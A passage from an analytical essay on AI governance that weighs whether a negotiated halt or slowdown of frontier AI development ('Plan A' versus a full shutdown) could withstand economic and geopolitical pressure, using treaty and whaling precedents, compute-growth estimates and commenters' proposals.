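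Even the argument about collapse is mostly about geopolitics. Alexander's examples are the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended during the war in Ukraine, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Neither ended because people wanted to recover lost growth. The economic argument is about public support. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan aims to let progress continue and give people something like a dividend because a shutdown would be hard to win support for. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

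Plan A expects long agreements to fail for many reasons, and rapid growth would protect against only some of them. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that forgone gains would end a halt.

### The reply from those who want a longer stop

Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he prefers a shutdown. He expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off from superintelligence, and he doubts that they would listen. He hopes Plan A might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

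In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author wrote that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Another participant asked why the shutdown scenario left out human intelligence enhancement, since people would use the extra time for it. An author answered that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster, as many of the people now racing to build it are very intelligent, and that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years. The participant replied that a smarter population would have options nobody can think of today. For anyone who wants a halt in order to wait for enhanced researchers, this exchange matters more than the growth figures, because a ten-year delay would end before those researchers could help.

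Another commenter wanted to make a shutdown less fragile by destroying many AI chips and the factories that make them. They expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal if the first collapsed. The author who replied thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more powerful in a world that had got rid of most of its computers.

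The commenter first guessed that destroying the supply chain would cause a stock market crash no more than twice as large as Plan A's. Others objected that investors would lose much more from a delay of a century than from one of a decade, and the commenter then revised Plan A's initial crash to 30% to 50% of the size of the crash from destroying the supply chain. So even a plan that promised triple-digit growth could begin with a serious crash, partly because investors would not know whether governments would lift the ceiling.

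A third commenter would stop general AI as soon as possible, allow a few narrow uses such as drug development, and let the abilities of 2026 models spread through the economy over the next 50 to 100 years. The commenter thinks most people would not want the world Plan A describes, even with a million dollars a year each. Polls suggest many voters would sympathise. But it is optimistic to assume that existing models would bring steady gains for fifty years, since the computer boom of the 1990s lasted about ten years.

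### Whether permitted AI relieves the pressure or feeds it

Permitted AI could satisfy much of the public's demand for AI. People who had a good chatbot, a driverless taxi and a steady supply of new medicines might see little reason to risk anything for more. If medicine also lowered death rates, waiting would do less harm by Bostrom's calculation. Companies would have profitable products to protect, and might lose their licences if they broke the rules.

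Some earlier bans that allowed exceptions have lasted. Tasmania kept its ban on genetic modification after allowing one kind of gene editing, and the 1963 nuclear test treaty, which permits underground tests, is still in force.

But the nuclear treaty also kept the weapons programmes going. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing it, and its laboratories remained large and influential. Countries did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

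Japan's whaling industry is a clearer warning, because a permitted activity preserved an organised interest there even though most of the demand had gone. An international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, with an exception for scientific research. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988 but continued to catch whales under the exception and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. In 2019, when few Japanese people ate much whale, Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling, using ships and crews that the research programme had kept in work for three decades.

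A commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out that during a pause, engineers could make existing models cheaper and build better tools around them, while academics continued research they expected to use later. When the pause ended, all of this work would go into the next models at once. Restricting this work would avoid the surge but increase the economic damage, and extreme restrictions would destroy the industry.

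The problem is greatest under a rising ceiling. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that Plan A would increase the world's computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year without the added computing power could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A company or government would therefore have an enormous amount to gain, very quickly, by resuming.

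Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them, and both would return to an agreed smaller stock. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats these preparations as essential, because a slowdown without them could be more dangerous than no slowdown. The preparations would have to work during a crisis, when each government would be tempted to keep its chips.

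Much depends on the hardware that permitted AI needs. The same essay mentions chips with a model's weights built into them, which can run only that model. A country that gradually moved its chatbots and medical systems to such chips could keep those services running without keeping hardware for training. Chip companies would still have something to sell, but their factories would remain useful for restarting AI development. People who wanted a better model would also have to wait for a new chip.

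Permitted AI would therefore probably do more to satisfy voters, who mostly want the benefits of AI, than cloud and chip companies, which also want growth. A government could accept the companies' dissatisfaction in the first decade, when sudden losses would be the greatest threat to the halt. But if it kept makers of general-purpose chips and large AI laboratories in business for thirty years, the halt would depend on them never finding a government willing to let them resume the halted work.
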